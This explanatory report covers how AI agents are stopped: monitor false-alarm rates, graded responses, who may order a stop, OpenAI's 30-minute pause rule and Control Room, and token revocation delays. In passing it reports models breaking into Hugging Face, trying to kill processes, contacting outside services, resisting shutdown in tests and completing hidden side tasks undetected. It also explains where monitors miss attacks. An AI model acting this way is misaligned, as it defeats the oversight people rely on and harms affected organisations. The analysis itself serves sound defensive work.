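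OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the misses were all of low severity, but it gives no numbers. In one of the misses, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command happened to time out before it could run. OpenAI's rating seems to reflect the timeout rather than what the model attempted, which looks more serious.

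OpenAI now uses the same approach in its products for Astra. When a chat pauses, the user can read the findings and, in many cases, let the agent continue. OpenAI advises leaving the task stopped if the user can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. Some chats, including some on mobile devices, end permanently. Developers also can't resume a conversation after their agent triggers a stop through OpenAI's API.

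### Shutdown without people

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses to lesser problems. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of the US Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, in a letter of 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November a monitoring system could send a stop order directly to Control Room, OpenAI's central service for halting research jobs.

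Whether a monitor should have that power depends on how often it is right. OpenAI's monitors in July were not running on the evaluations involved, but it claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so a test on the same incident probably overstates the monitor's accuracy.

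A later case is more persuasive because nobody could have tuned the monitor to it beforehand. OpenAI says its monitor detected a model in training that contacted an outside chatbot in September, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. But this is one success, reported by the company itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

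### When most alarms are false

The false alarm rate matters so much because harmful sessions are rare. In the following invented example, 10 of 100,000 sessions are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, the same rate as the two-stage system above.

| Sessions | Number | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | about 100 |
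| Total | 100,000 | about 109 |

Only 9 of about 109 stops, or 8 per cent, are justified. The monitor misjudges one harmless session in a thousand, but harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by ten thousand to one.

Pausing can still be worthwhile when only 8 per cent of alarms are real. In the earlier example, a needless stop cost $2,000 an hour and a real compromise $50,000, so pausing was worthwhile above 3.8 per cent. If each of the 109 sessions pauses for an hour for review, the false alarms cost $200,000 and the justified stops prevent $450,000 of harm.

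This result depends on stopped sessions being able to resume. If a stop destroys the session's work, adding the earlier $12,000 restart cost, the threshold for a one-hour review rises to about 22 per cent, and the automated stops do more damage than they prevent. A monitor that pauses sessions can therefore raise many more false alarms than one that ends them and still prevent more damage than it causes.

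Whether a monitor is worth having also depends on where it runs. With the original costs, about 4.4 sessions in 100,000 have to be harmful for the pauses to justify their cost. A monitor with the same accuracy could therefore be worth having on experiments with hacking tools but a net loss on routine office work.

Halving the false alarms raises the share of stops that are justified from 8 to 15 per cent, while catching the last of the ten harmful sessions raises it only to 9. The usual way to halve false alarms is to require stronger evidence before a stop, but this lets more harmful sessions through.

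With these numbers, a reviewer who cleared every alarm without reading it would be right 92 per cent of the time, so the fatigue that O'Brien and colleagues warn about would be hard to spot from her record.

### Missed cases

The example assumes that a monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful sessions, which may be too generous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's own monitoring caught 50 per cent of malicious behaviour, according to the company's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Of 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times, half were never caught and only 8 were caught every time.

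The 50 per cent matches the share of attacks that the monitoring caught at least once. It can't be the average detection rate in those trials, because 20 attacks always escaped, 8 never did and the other 12 escaped sometimes, which puts the average between 23 and 47 per cent. At a detection rate of 23 per cent, only about 2 per cent of the stops in the base-rate example would be justified, too few to make a pause worthwhile.

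Half of the attacks escaped the monitoring ten times in a row. If the monitoring had an even chance of catching any attack on each attempt, only about one attack in a thousand would do so. The misses are therefore systematic, and running the same monitor again would add little, but a different kind of check might catch what it misses. The attacks were specially designed for the test, so the figures don't show how much ordinary misbehaviour the monitoring misses.

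In another test, VentureBeat reports, Opus 4.6 completed suspicious side tasks 18 per cent of the time without setting off a monitor that used Anthropic's internal threshold. The monitor did not necessarily catch the other 82 per cent, since the model may sometimes have failed at the task. VentureBeat presents the result as a warning to businesses that use agents, while Anthropic cites it as evidence that a model with hidden goals would very probably get caught. Both readings are possible, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly gives the monitor many chances to catch it, but one that needs to succeed only once has a fair chance of avoiding detection. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched.

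A monitor also can't trigger a stop for activity it doesn't cover. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Logs would have made the gap easier to notice and the exchanges easier to check afterwards. OpenAI had a similar gap in July. Making a monitor more accurate doesn't close such gaps, but an operator can find them by comparing a list of everything that runs with a list of what the monitor covers.

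A weak monitor is still useful if its false alarms cause little disruption, since one that catches half of the harmful sessions stops that half early. The danger is that an organisation will rely on it and remove the fixed limits and human approvals that would have contained the other half.

### Graded response

Stopping an agent completely can disrupt other work that depends on it. NHI Mgmt Group, which works on the security of software identities, argues that stopping an agent in the middle of a regulated process, such as moving money or looking up patient records, can cause a second incident, because the process breaks off and staff have to recover the lost context by hand. The proposed remedy is to narrow the agent's permissions in stages, for instance from full access to a few tools, then to read-only access, then to none. The group's analysis draws on a blog post by Cerbos, which sells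 authorisation software and so has an interest in the conclusion.

This *graded response* also makes sense numerically. Removing one of the agent's tools was earlier assumed to cost $200 an hour and prevent 80 per cent of the harm. The table applies those figures to an alarm that has an 8 per cent chance of being true.

| Response | Expected cost per hour | Cheapest when the chance of compromise is |
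|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent alone | about $4,100 | below 0.5 per cent |
| Remove one tool | about $1,000 | 0.5 to 15 per cent |
| Pause the agent | about $1,800 | above 15 per cent |

A company could therefore let software remove the tool on a weak signal but require stronger evidence, or a person's decision, before a full stop. TechTarget similarly advises slowing the agent down when spending is unexpected and using an immediate global stop only for faults where the possible damage outweighs the disruption.

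Severe and fast harm is an exception to starting with the mildest measure. If the first harmful action could be irreversible, the software should go straight to a full stop, because it has only one chance to prevent that action. Pausing is also the better choice at 8 per cent if removing a tool would prevent only 20 per cent of the harm, because the agent can do most of its damage in other ways.

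### Stops that an attacker provokes

Some attackers may want to trigger the stop. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to make it look compromised, much as a stranger can lock someone out of an account by repeatedly entering the wrong password. A competitor could disrupt a firm's sales agent this way without breaking into anything. The damage is greater if the victim can't resume the work, as when OpenAI's monitor stops a conversation through its programming interface. An attacker could also cause false alarms until tired staff loosen the threshold, then begin the real attack.

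Part of the answer is to keep the stop as small as the evidence allows. Axios describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. If suspicious text arrives in one session, the software can pause that session and leave the others running, so an attacker has to trigger a stop in each one separately. A wider stop should require a signal that outsiders can't easily fake, such as someone using the agent's credential from an unfamiliar computer. An outsider who sets off that alarm may really have the credential, in which case the stop is justified.

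Attackers gain less from triggering an automatic response if it only narrows the agent's permissions, but they can still do harm. An attacker who learns that a certain message puts an agent into read-only mode can send that message at any time. For an agent that makes payments, read-only mode is as bad as a full stop, so the firm needs another way to make urgent payments while it investigates.

### Who sets the threshold

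The people who set a threshold are often also responsible for keeping the service running. OpenAI says it made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often without weakening the safeguards. That is possible if the monitor has become better at distinguishing harmful sessions from harmless ones. But a higher threshold would also reduce interruptions, and outsiders can't tell which change occurred unless OpenAI publishes how many harmful sessions the monitor misses. OpenAI could replay the same recorded incidents after each change and publish how many the monitor still catches.

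Graded response reduces this conflict of interest because the mild measures cost the company little. The managers in the earlier example, who gave their own losses five times the weight, would leave the agent running at 8 per cent if a pause were the only option. If they could remove a single tool instead, their threshold would be 2.4 per cent, so they would remove it.

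## Stops that people decide on

When software raises an alarm but people decide whether to stop the AI system, the system keeps running while they work out what happened and agree on what to do. Deliberation may take up little of that time, because people also have to wake up, find the right records, reach each other and establish who may give the order.

### From the alarm to the order

The table traces one alarm through a committee procedure at a company whose senior staff are not on call at night. The times are invented and add up to the 2.5-hour and 18-hour stops used earlier.

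| Step | Alarm on Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Alarm on Saturday, 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| First responder opens the alarm | 5 min | 20 min |
| Responder grades its severity | 15 min | 40 min |
| Specialists explain what the system did | 30 min | 5 h |
| People with authority meet | 45 min | 8 h |
| They decide | 45 min | 3 h 30 min |
| Engineers receive the order and carry it out | 10 min | 30 min |
| Total | 2 h 30 min | 18 h |

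A company can make the first step quick at any hour. OpenAI's security team has someone on call around the clock, according to the company's enterprise privacy terms as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records such terms. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September 2026, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitoring system raised it. But having security engineers on call at night saves little time if they need approval from an executive who isn't on call.

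The severity grade determines whom the responder wakes. Tech Policy Press (2024) recommends grading incidents by possible impact and urgency, so that teams handle the worst ones first. A responder who grades an alarm too low delays every later step, and nobody notices the mistake because nobody else has heard about the alarm. Software can do the grading, but it may also be late. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes an earlier OpenAI system that graded each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended. An agent that works on one task for hours may do damage before those 30 minutes begin.

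Specialists are needed because the responder often lacks context. She can see that an agent read a password file, but only the researcher who designed the task may know whether it was supposed to. Warnings can also get stuck in another part of the company, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Software can help by collecting context before it alerts anyone. For sensitive work, OpenAI's monitoring system now compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). This delays the alert slightly but shortens the human review.

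Unclear ownership does the most harm when a committee needs to meet. If the product and security teams each think the decision belongs to the other, both can spend an hour waiting. Tech Policy Press recommends that companies name the owners and decision-makers beforehand. In December 2024, it found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release.

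Requiring more members to take part also makes a quick meeting less likely. Suppose a committee has five members, each with an 80 per cent chance of being reachable within half an hour. All five are reachable only 33 per cent of the time, but at least three are reachable 94 per cent of the time, so a committee that can act with three members will usually be able to meet quickly. This calculation assumes that each member's availability is independent of the others', which is false if they all live in the same city and are asleep at the same time.

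The people deciding on a stop may want legal advice once they meet. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI developers on safety, OpenAI said its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams coordinate closely when responding to incidents. Lawyers may want to check whether customers' contracts allow an interruption, whether the company has to notify anyone, and what evidence it must keep. A company can answer many of these questions before any incident. It should also let lawyers draft the notices after a pause has begun, since the pause seldom depends on their wording.

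Commercial pressure affects the decision because a stop has visible costs. OpenAI acknowledged that tightening its research security after the July break-in was very expensive and delayed its research. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The harm that an early stop prevents never appears in anyone's accounts, so a manager who orders one may find it hard to show that it was worth the money.

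Waiting for certainty can delay a stop more than anything else. A committee that wants to know exactly what happened before it acts has to wait for the investigation to finish, although by the earlier cost comparison a temporary pause may be worthwhile long before then.

Finally, someone has to turn the decision into an order that engineers can carry out. The order should identify the jobs, accounts and permissions concerned. "Shut down the sales agent" is too vague if the company runs forty copies of it under different accounts, and the engineers will have to ask questions before they can act.

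### Who decides at the developers

OpenAI divides decisions about its models among several bodies.

| Body at OpenAI | What it decides | What the decision applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and research staff on call | Whether to pause an activity after a severe alert | Research that is already running |
| Safety Advisory Group | Which safeguards to recommend | Models that may be released or move to another stage |
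| Leadership | Whether to accept those recommendations | The same models |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Whether to delay a release | Major releases, with oversight of the bodies above |

The middle two rows follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, which it is now revising. The board committee gained its power over releases in 2024. Quartz reports that the committee, together with the full board, can delay a model until the company has resolved safety concerns. The committee also receives reports on models after release, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. These reports could show a pattern that a responder handling single alerts would miss, but they arrive too slowly to help stop an agent that is already copying files.

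OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the current procedure. A model in research needs one safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it and another before outside users can. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group may never see some of them.

These bodies can also affect running systems, though more slowly. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of evaluations, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day. The conclusion brought stricter security requirements, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra training runs and other workloads were still on hold until they met them. Several days is a reasonable time to spend assessing what a model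 can do, but it would be far too long if the model were already breaking into another company.

Other developers' policies also focus on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Six developers do both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere does neither. The conditions apply when dangerous capabilities emerge before the developer has adequate safeguards. They might not cover a model with ordinary abilities whose credentials have leaked, which is consistent with Perez's finding that the three largest developers' frameworks have no rule for halting a running model. The comparison dates from December 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

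Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it has a named incident commander, a duty roster that covers every hour of the week, and a written threshold for starting an emergency response. It also said it can return all users to an earlier model within 12 hours. If a rollback takes that long, the faulty model would stay in use for half a day even if the incident commander decided in one minute. The institute's comparison of eight developers' incident reporting includes such details only for OpenAI and Z.ai, and both companies supplied the details themselves.

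### The case for committees

A committee is useful when people with different knowledge would interpret the same evidence differently. Developers test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into practice computers, so a log of stolen passwords may come from a successful test. A security engineer might recognise the theft, and the researcher who set up the test might recognise that the passwords belonged to a company outside the test, but neither could be sure alone that something had gone wrong.

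A stop can also harm people whom the security team doesn't know about. The staff who deal with customers may know that a hospital uses the agent to schedule operations and needs an hour to switch to its manual procedure. With that information, the company might remove one of the agent's tools instead of stopping the agent.

Customers, employees and regulators may later ask why the company stopped a system or left it on. A committee can answer them if it records its evidence and reasons. But shared responsibility can protect the members from blame, especially if the record shows only that they agreed. The record should therefore name whoever argued for leaving the system on.

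A group also protects against one person's mistake. Suppose three reviewers judge an alarm independently, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whether the system is harmless or compromised. The voting rule then greatly affects how often the group is wrong.

| Votes needed to stop the system | Harmless system stopped | Compromised system left running |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
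| Two of three | 2.8 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| All three | 0.1 per cent | 27.1 per cent |

A majority vote of three reviewers leads to fewer needless stops than a single reviewer's decision, and leaves fewer compromised systems running. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates needless stops, but it leaves more than a quarter of compromised systems running. A company that requires several departments to approve a stop has in effect chosen unanimity, perhaps without meaning to. Voting also helps less if all three reviewers rely on the same mistaken summary, because their errors are then no longer independent.

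When one person has sole authority to stop AI systems, the risk of abuse is hard to quantify. An executive might leave a compromised system running because it is profitable, or stop a rival's project. An attacker who took over the executive's account could shut down the company's agents or clear an alarm the attack had set off. Requiring a second person to agree makes each of these harder, but finding that person may take too long when a stop is urgent.

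### Letting one person stop the system

Companies can keep the committee's judgement without waiting for it. The next table applies four arrangements to the two alarms above. The named executive is on call and takes 10 minutes to decide once she has the severity grade.

| Who may order the stop | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Saturday, 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| The committee | 2 h 30 min | 18 h |
| One named executive | 40 min | 1 h 40 min |
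| The first responder, after grading the alarm | 30 min | 1 h 30 min |
| The first responder, on opening the alarm | 15 min | 50 min |

Replacing the committee with one executive saves more than 16 hours on Saturday. Giving the power to the first responder instead saves only another 10 minutes. A company that hesitates to let junior staff stop a system can therefore get most of the benefit by authorizing one named person to stop it alone, provided she answers her phone. She needs a deputy for when she doesn't answer, and both need the authority in writing, or they will call colleagues for reassurance.

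Giving *any staff member* the power to order a stop, as Toyota does with its Andon cord, helps most when nobody has written a threshold for the failure. An employee in customer support may hear of strange behaviour before any monitor reports it. The drawback, as the voting table shows, is that one mistaken person can stop a harmless system, and a workforce has far more than the table's three members. The company can reduce the disruption by limiting what a single employee may do, for example to pausing one agent for an hour while someone more senior investigates. It also has to protect employees who stop a system in good faith and turn out to be wrong, because if the first one is reprimanded, others will ask permission before they act.

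The fastest arrangement in the table is to stop first and review afterwards. OpenAI does this with customers' agents, although it tells developers that a flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions or that the user broke a rule. A person examines the case while the agent is off. This works well for a conversation, because stopping one usually affects a single customer. A committee might still keep the decision to withdraw a whole model for itself and leave smaller pauses to individuals.

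OpenAI's researchers have the technical ability to stop a job on their own. CIOL reports that a researcher can instruct Control Room to end a job, and that the 35-second limit starts only when the instruction arrives. Whether a researcher may do this to a colleague's job depends on the company's rules. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, but it hasn't published their names or positions.

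### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI published a rule for pausing its own research. If its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams with a highest-priority alert. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false.

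In ordinary escalation, a system keeps running until the person who wants to stop it persuades others that something is wrong. Under OpenAI's rule, the person who wants it to continue has to show that the alarm is false, so missing logs, an absent specialist or a disagreement among the teams becomes a reason to pause. OpenAI had applied the same burden of proof to Astra, which it treated as possibly critical because it could not rule that out.

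In a hypothetical example, 8 of 100 severe alerts are real, the same share as in the earlier example of a monitor. Within half an hour, the responders clear 60 of the 92 false alerts and confirm 3 of the real ones, leaving 37 unresolved, 5 of them real. Without a deadline, the company pauses only the 3 confirmed cases, whereas with one it also pauses the 37 unresolved cases. The deadline therefore stops 5 more compromised runs but causes 32 needless pauses.

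An alert still unresolved after the half hour has a 14 per cent chance of being real, up from 8 per cent when it was new, because the responders have removed so many false ones. With the hourly costs used earlier, a pause is worthwhile when that chance is above 3.8 per cent.

The result reverses if real compromises are easier to recognise than false alarms. If the responders confirm 7 of the 8 real cases within half an hour but clear only 32 of the false ones, 61 alerts remain, of which only one (1.6 per cent) is real. Pausing all 61 then does more damage than it prevents. A company can find out which case applies to it by recording how long its responders take to resolve true and false alerts.

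The rule would probably have been fast enough in July. When OpenAI reconstructed the Hugging Face incident, its current monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Diario TI. Another half hour of review would still have left more than a day. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this reconstruction.

The deadline also gives staff a reason to clear alerts too readily. Researchers who would lose days of work have half an hour to find an innocent explanation, and a tired security engineer may accept it. The word "conclusively" in OpenAI's 18 August post sets a high standard, but in its second post, on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that responders must "establish" that the alert is false. OpenAI does not explain in either post who checks that responders were right to clear an alert.

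The half-hour deadline applies only to alerts that the monitoring system grades as most severe. If the system gives a real break-in a lower grade, the responders have no deadline.

### What "expected to" leaves open

Press reports made the rule sound stricter than OpenAI's own wording. SecurityWeek wrote that responders are "required" to pause the activity, and Forlini wrote that the procedures call for an immediate pause. The Next Web wrote that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in time, which sounds automatic.

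OpenAI wrote only that the teams "are expected to pause the activity". That wording allows exceptions, and OpenAI hasn't explained who may grant one or what happens to staff who let a run continue. A research director might ask for another twenty minutes because the run has almost finished. The responders would have good grounds to refuse but might not feel able to.

The rule also leaves unclear who is responsible for ordering the pause. OpenAI's August posts mention safety, security and research teams in one place and researchers and security engineers in another. According to Diario TI, the October system sends the most urgent alerts to the security and training teams. If several teams receive the same page, each may assume that another will order the pause. Naming one of the people on duty as the decision-maker would make the responsibility clear without changing the deadline. OpenAI described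 the arrangement as its "current implementation", so it may already have changed.

An automatic timer would start when the alert went out and stop the run after 30 minutes unless someone had cleared the alert. OpenAI's rule requires a person to act at the end of the half hour. If the page went to a phone with a flat battery, the timer would still stop the run, but under OpenAI's rule the run would continue until somebody noticed. A timer would also remove the pressure on a junior responder, who wouldn't have to order a costly pause over a director's objections. To keep the run going, the director would have to clear the alert in his own name.

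OpenAI appears to have the parts for such a timer, since its monitoring system can already send stop orders to Control Room. The company could have the system send one whenever an alert stays open for 30 minutes. OpenAI also plans a fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, which would not wait for people.

With a timer, anyone who can cause alerts faster than staff can clear them could halt a company's research, and a badly tuned monitor could do the same by accident on a holiday weekend. Reviewers will sometimes need more time, so the timer has to allow extensions, but if anyone can extend it without limit, the system stays on by default again. A company could allow one extension, require a second person to approve it, and narrow the system's permissions in the meantime.

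## How a stop order takes effect

An order to stop an AI system takes effect only when it reaches a point where something can refuse the system's next action. An agent works in a cycle that has several such points. A program sends the task to a model, and the model replies with a next step, such as looking up a customer. The program carries out that step by calling a tool, which uses a credential to reach another service over the network. The result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. Breaking the cycle at any point halts the agent's progress, but what keeps running depends on where it is broken.

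### Where a stop can act

| Where the stop acts | What stops | What continues | Who else feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The program that runs the cycle | Remote jobs, queued messages, sub-agents, a thief using a leaked key | Usually nobody, though unsaved work is lost |
| Its credentials | New access to services that check them | Access through other credentials, and through tokens that nobody rechecks | Everything that shares the credential |
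| The gateway to its tools | Calls that pass through the gateway | Calls that bypass it, and work that a service has already accepted | One agent or one tool, if the gateway can tell them apart |
| The network | Traffic to and from the machine | Damage on the machine itself, and remote jobs | Every program on the same machine or cluster |
| The servers that run the model | New output from the model | Scripts that the agent has already started | One job or every user, depending on how the servers identify requests |

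The most obvious way to stop an agent is to end its process. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reports that some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a stop must not rely on the agent's cooperation. The operating system can kill the process directly, but a killed process can't cancel jobs it has already sent elsewhere.

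Cancelling a credential works wherever the agent is running, but its side effects depend on how carefully the organisation issued credentials. If ten agents share one account, revoking it stops all ten. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes designs that avoid this by having a custodian hold the password, check what the agent may do, and perform the operation itself. The agent has no password to leak, and the operator can withdraw one agent's permission without changing the password for the rest.

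Such a custodian is a kind of tool gateway. It can block payments while still letting the agent read invoices, so it is the best place to apply the partial measures discussed earlier. It has no effect on a tool that a developer forgot to route through it.

An operator can cut an agent's network access without knowing which tools the agent uses. OpenAI now places its research models in sandboxes inside virtual machines and cuts the entire cluster off from the internet at the network and cloud level. An agent confined this way can still delete files it has access to. If an operator waits for an alarm before cutting off a cluster, every other job that needs the connection fails too.

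An operator can stop an agent from choosing new steps by cutting off its access to its model, whatever tools and passwords the agent holds. This works only if the operator controls the servers running the model, so it can't stop agents using downloaded copies. It can also be very disruptive. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its frontier models for all research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, but then had to examine the workloads one at a time.

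Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants another switch in the hardware, below all of these. According to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*, he argued that safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware can be trusted and that someone can shut it off. This switch would still work if an agent had taken over the software above it, but it would also stop every other job on the same chips.

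### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026. It acts at the model servers but can stop a single job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system connected to every research workload that gets output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

A researcher's job first registers with Control Room and receives an identifier that links it to an approved *safety case*, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. OpenAI requires a safety case for any job in which a model acts as an agent. The job attaches the identifier to each request it makes to an *inference engine*, a copy of the model running on OpenAI's chips. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.

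To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. From then on, the engines refuse the job's requests. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the refusal applies to every engine and every model the job uses, so the job can't continue by switching to another model.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI put the stop command in its inference engines, the software that runs the models, so that it would work even if a job's own code was broken. OpenAI chose the engines because they are far fewer and more uniform than the jobs' code, which its researchers write themselves and change often. The stop may not work if someone runs a model on an engine that doesn't check for permission, so OpenAI continually searches its infrastructure for such cases, using ordinary programs and AI agents.

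The stop can take up to 35 seconds because engines don't check with Control Room for every request. They reuse recent permissions, which Raj describes as a caching layer for handling the volume of traffic. For example, if an engine receives 100 requests a second from one job and may reuse a permission for 30 seconds (invented figures), it checks with Control Room once every 3,000 requests. Without the cache, it would have to check for every request, and a slow reply would delay the research.

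OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room could send each stop order straight to the engines, which could discard their stored permissions at once. But messages can get lost, so the permissions should still expire after a short time.

The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction, so they exclude any time engineers spend receiving an order and passing it on. The figure also comes from OpenAI itself, and CIOL points out that the company has not disclosed independent results showing how the system performs under different operating conditions. A test run when few jobs are active would be weak evidence of how the system performs when thousands are running and part of the network has failed.

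Control Room covers OpenAI's internal research but not the models its customers use. Raj reports that the company's customer-facing servers are more centralised and already have their own way to take a model down.

Even within research, the stop blocks only the model's output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) notes that the workload's code keeps running. If the model has already started a script that copies files, the script can finish without further output from the model. If an agent managed to start a second job, that job would have its own identifier, and someone would have to find and stop it separately. OpenAI therefore still needs its sandboxes and network controls after Control Room has blocked a model's output.

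### The longest possible delay

Control Room's delay is one case of a general limit. Suppose an order arrives just after a system has checked its permission. The system can go on starting actions until the stored permission expires, and the last of them still has to finish. So:

worst delay = lifetime of a cached permission or token + longest in-flight action

Many services accept any unexpired token with a genuine signature, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. If a token lasts 60 minutes and the operator revokes it just after the agent receives it, the agent keeps its access for nearly the full hour. If revocation is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the agent keeps its access for an average of 30 minutes afterward. Harmful actions can continue after the token expires. In the 60-minute case, if the agent starts a 10-minute data export just before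 expiry, the export ends about 70 minutes after the revocation.

| Design | Lifetime of the permission | Longest action | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, never rechecked | 60 min | 10 min | 70 min |
| 5-minute token, never rechecked | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min |
| 60-minute token, rechecked every 30 seconds | 30 s | 10 min | 10 min 30 s |
| Fresh check before every action | 0 | 10 min | 10 min |
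| Fresh check, and the service can abort an export within 5 seconds | 0 | 5 s | 5 s |

Shortening the token's lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 removes most of the delay. Further checks save little time after that, because the export takes longer than everything else. The operator then needs a way to abort the export at the service running it.

*VERA* (2026), which proposes a method of revoking permissions that agents pass to one another, advises operators to plan for v × (TTL + δ) operations after a revocation, where v is the number of operations per second, TTL is the lifetime of the permission, and δ is the time the revocation takes to spread. If the revocation takes 5 seconds to spread, an agent that makes 10 calls a second could make 36,050 calls after its permission is revoked if that permission lasts 60 minutes, or 350 if it lasts 30 seconds.

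The bound holds only if the agent can't renew its permission. Cancelling a token delays the agent by at most an hour if it can still request another. Cache delays can also add up. If a gateway stores permissions for one minute and copies them from a server whose records may be five minutes old, the gateway can act on information six minutes old. The delay for an in-flight action includes any time it spends waiting, so a payment queued on Friday to run on Monday has a delay of three days.

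The published accounts of Control Room describe a check before each request. If the engine doesn't check again while it is writing, a long answer that began just before the permission expired could continue past the 35 seconds. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's definition of the limit as the time until further progress is impossible. This suggests that OpenAI's engines cut such answers short or that the answers are brief enough to finish within the limit.

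### When the permission service fails

Control Room fails closed, The Insider reports, so if a fault or an attacker disables it, the engines block all requests until it returns. In November this already applied to research on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days.

For decades, web browsers have had to decide whether to trust a website when they can't check if its credentials have been revoked. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and if someone steals the private key behind it, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it. A browser can check a published list of revoked certificates, or ask the authority about a single certificate through a protocol called OCSP. For years, most browsers that asked and got no answer accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing would have made thousands of websites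 unreachable whenever an authority's server had a fault. But a thief who can intercept a visitor's traffic to impersonate a website can usually block the query too, so the check gave little protection against stolen keys.

Browser makers mostly avoided the problem by making browsers check a stored list instead of waiting for a live answer. Google's Chrome stopped making these queries by default in 2012 and now receives a list of selected revocations with its updates. CRLite, one of the earlier methods that *VERA* cites, compresses the full set of revoked certificates into a file small enough for each browser to store. A stored list can be hours out of date, so browsers accept a known delay in place of the risk of getting no answer. Browser makers and certificate authorities also agreed in 2025 to shorten the maximum life of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47, which limits how long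 a missed revocation can do harm.

A company can compare the costs of having its agents fail closed or fail open. Suppose its permission service is down for four hours a year, and that a needless stop costs $2,000 an hour and a real compromise $50,000 an hour, as before. Failing closed costs $8,000 a year. If the company has two real compromises a year and outages occur at random, each stop order has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of arriving during an outage, so failing open costs less than $200 a year. But if one of the two attackers can cause the four-hour outage, failing open costs $200,000.

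Failing open therefore protects reasonably well against accidents but very poorly against attackers. Failing closed lets anyone who can crash the permission service halt everything that depends on it. The company can use different rules for different actions. During an outage, a hospital's agent could keep reading the surgery schedule while the gateway refuses every request to change a prescription.

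Some software fails open, letting actions proceed when a check fails, even when its users haven't chosen that. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, lets users add a hook that checks each tool call before it runs. According to *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls in several frameworks, CrewAI lets the call proceed if the hook hits an unexpected error. If a firm relied on such a hook to enforce a revocation and the hook crashed, the revoked agent could still make the call.

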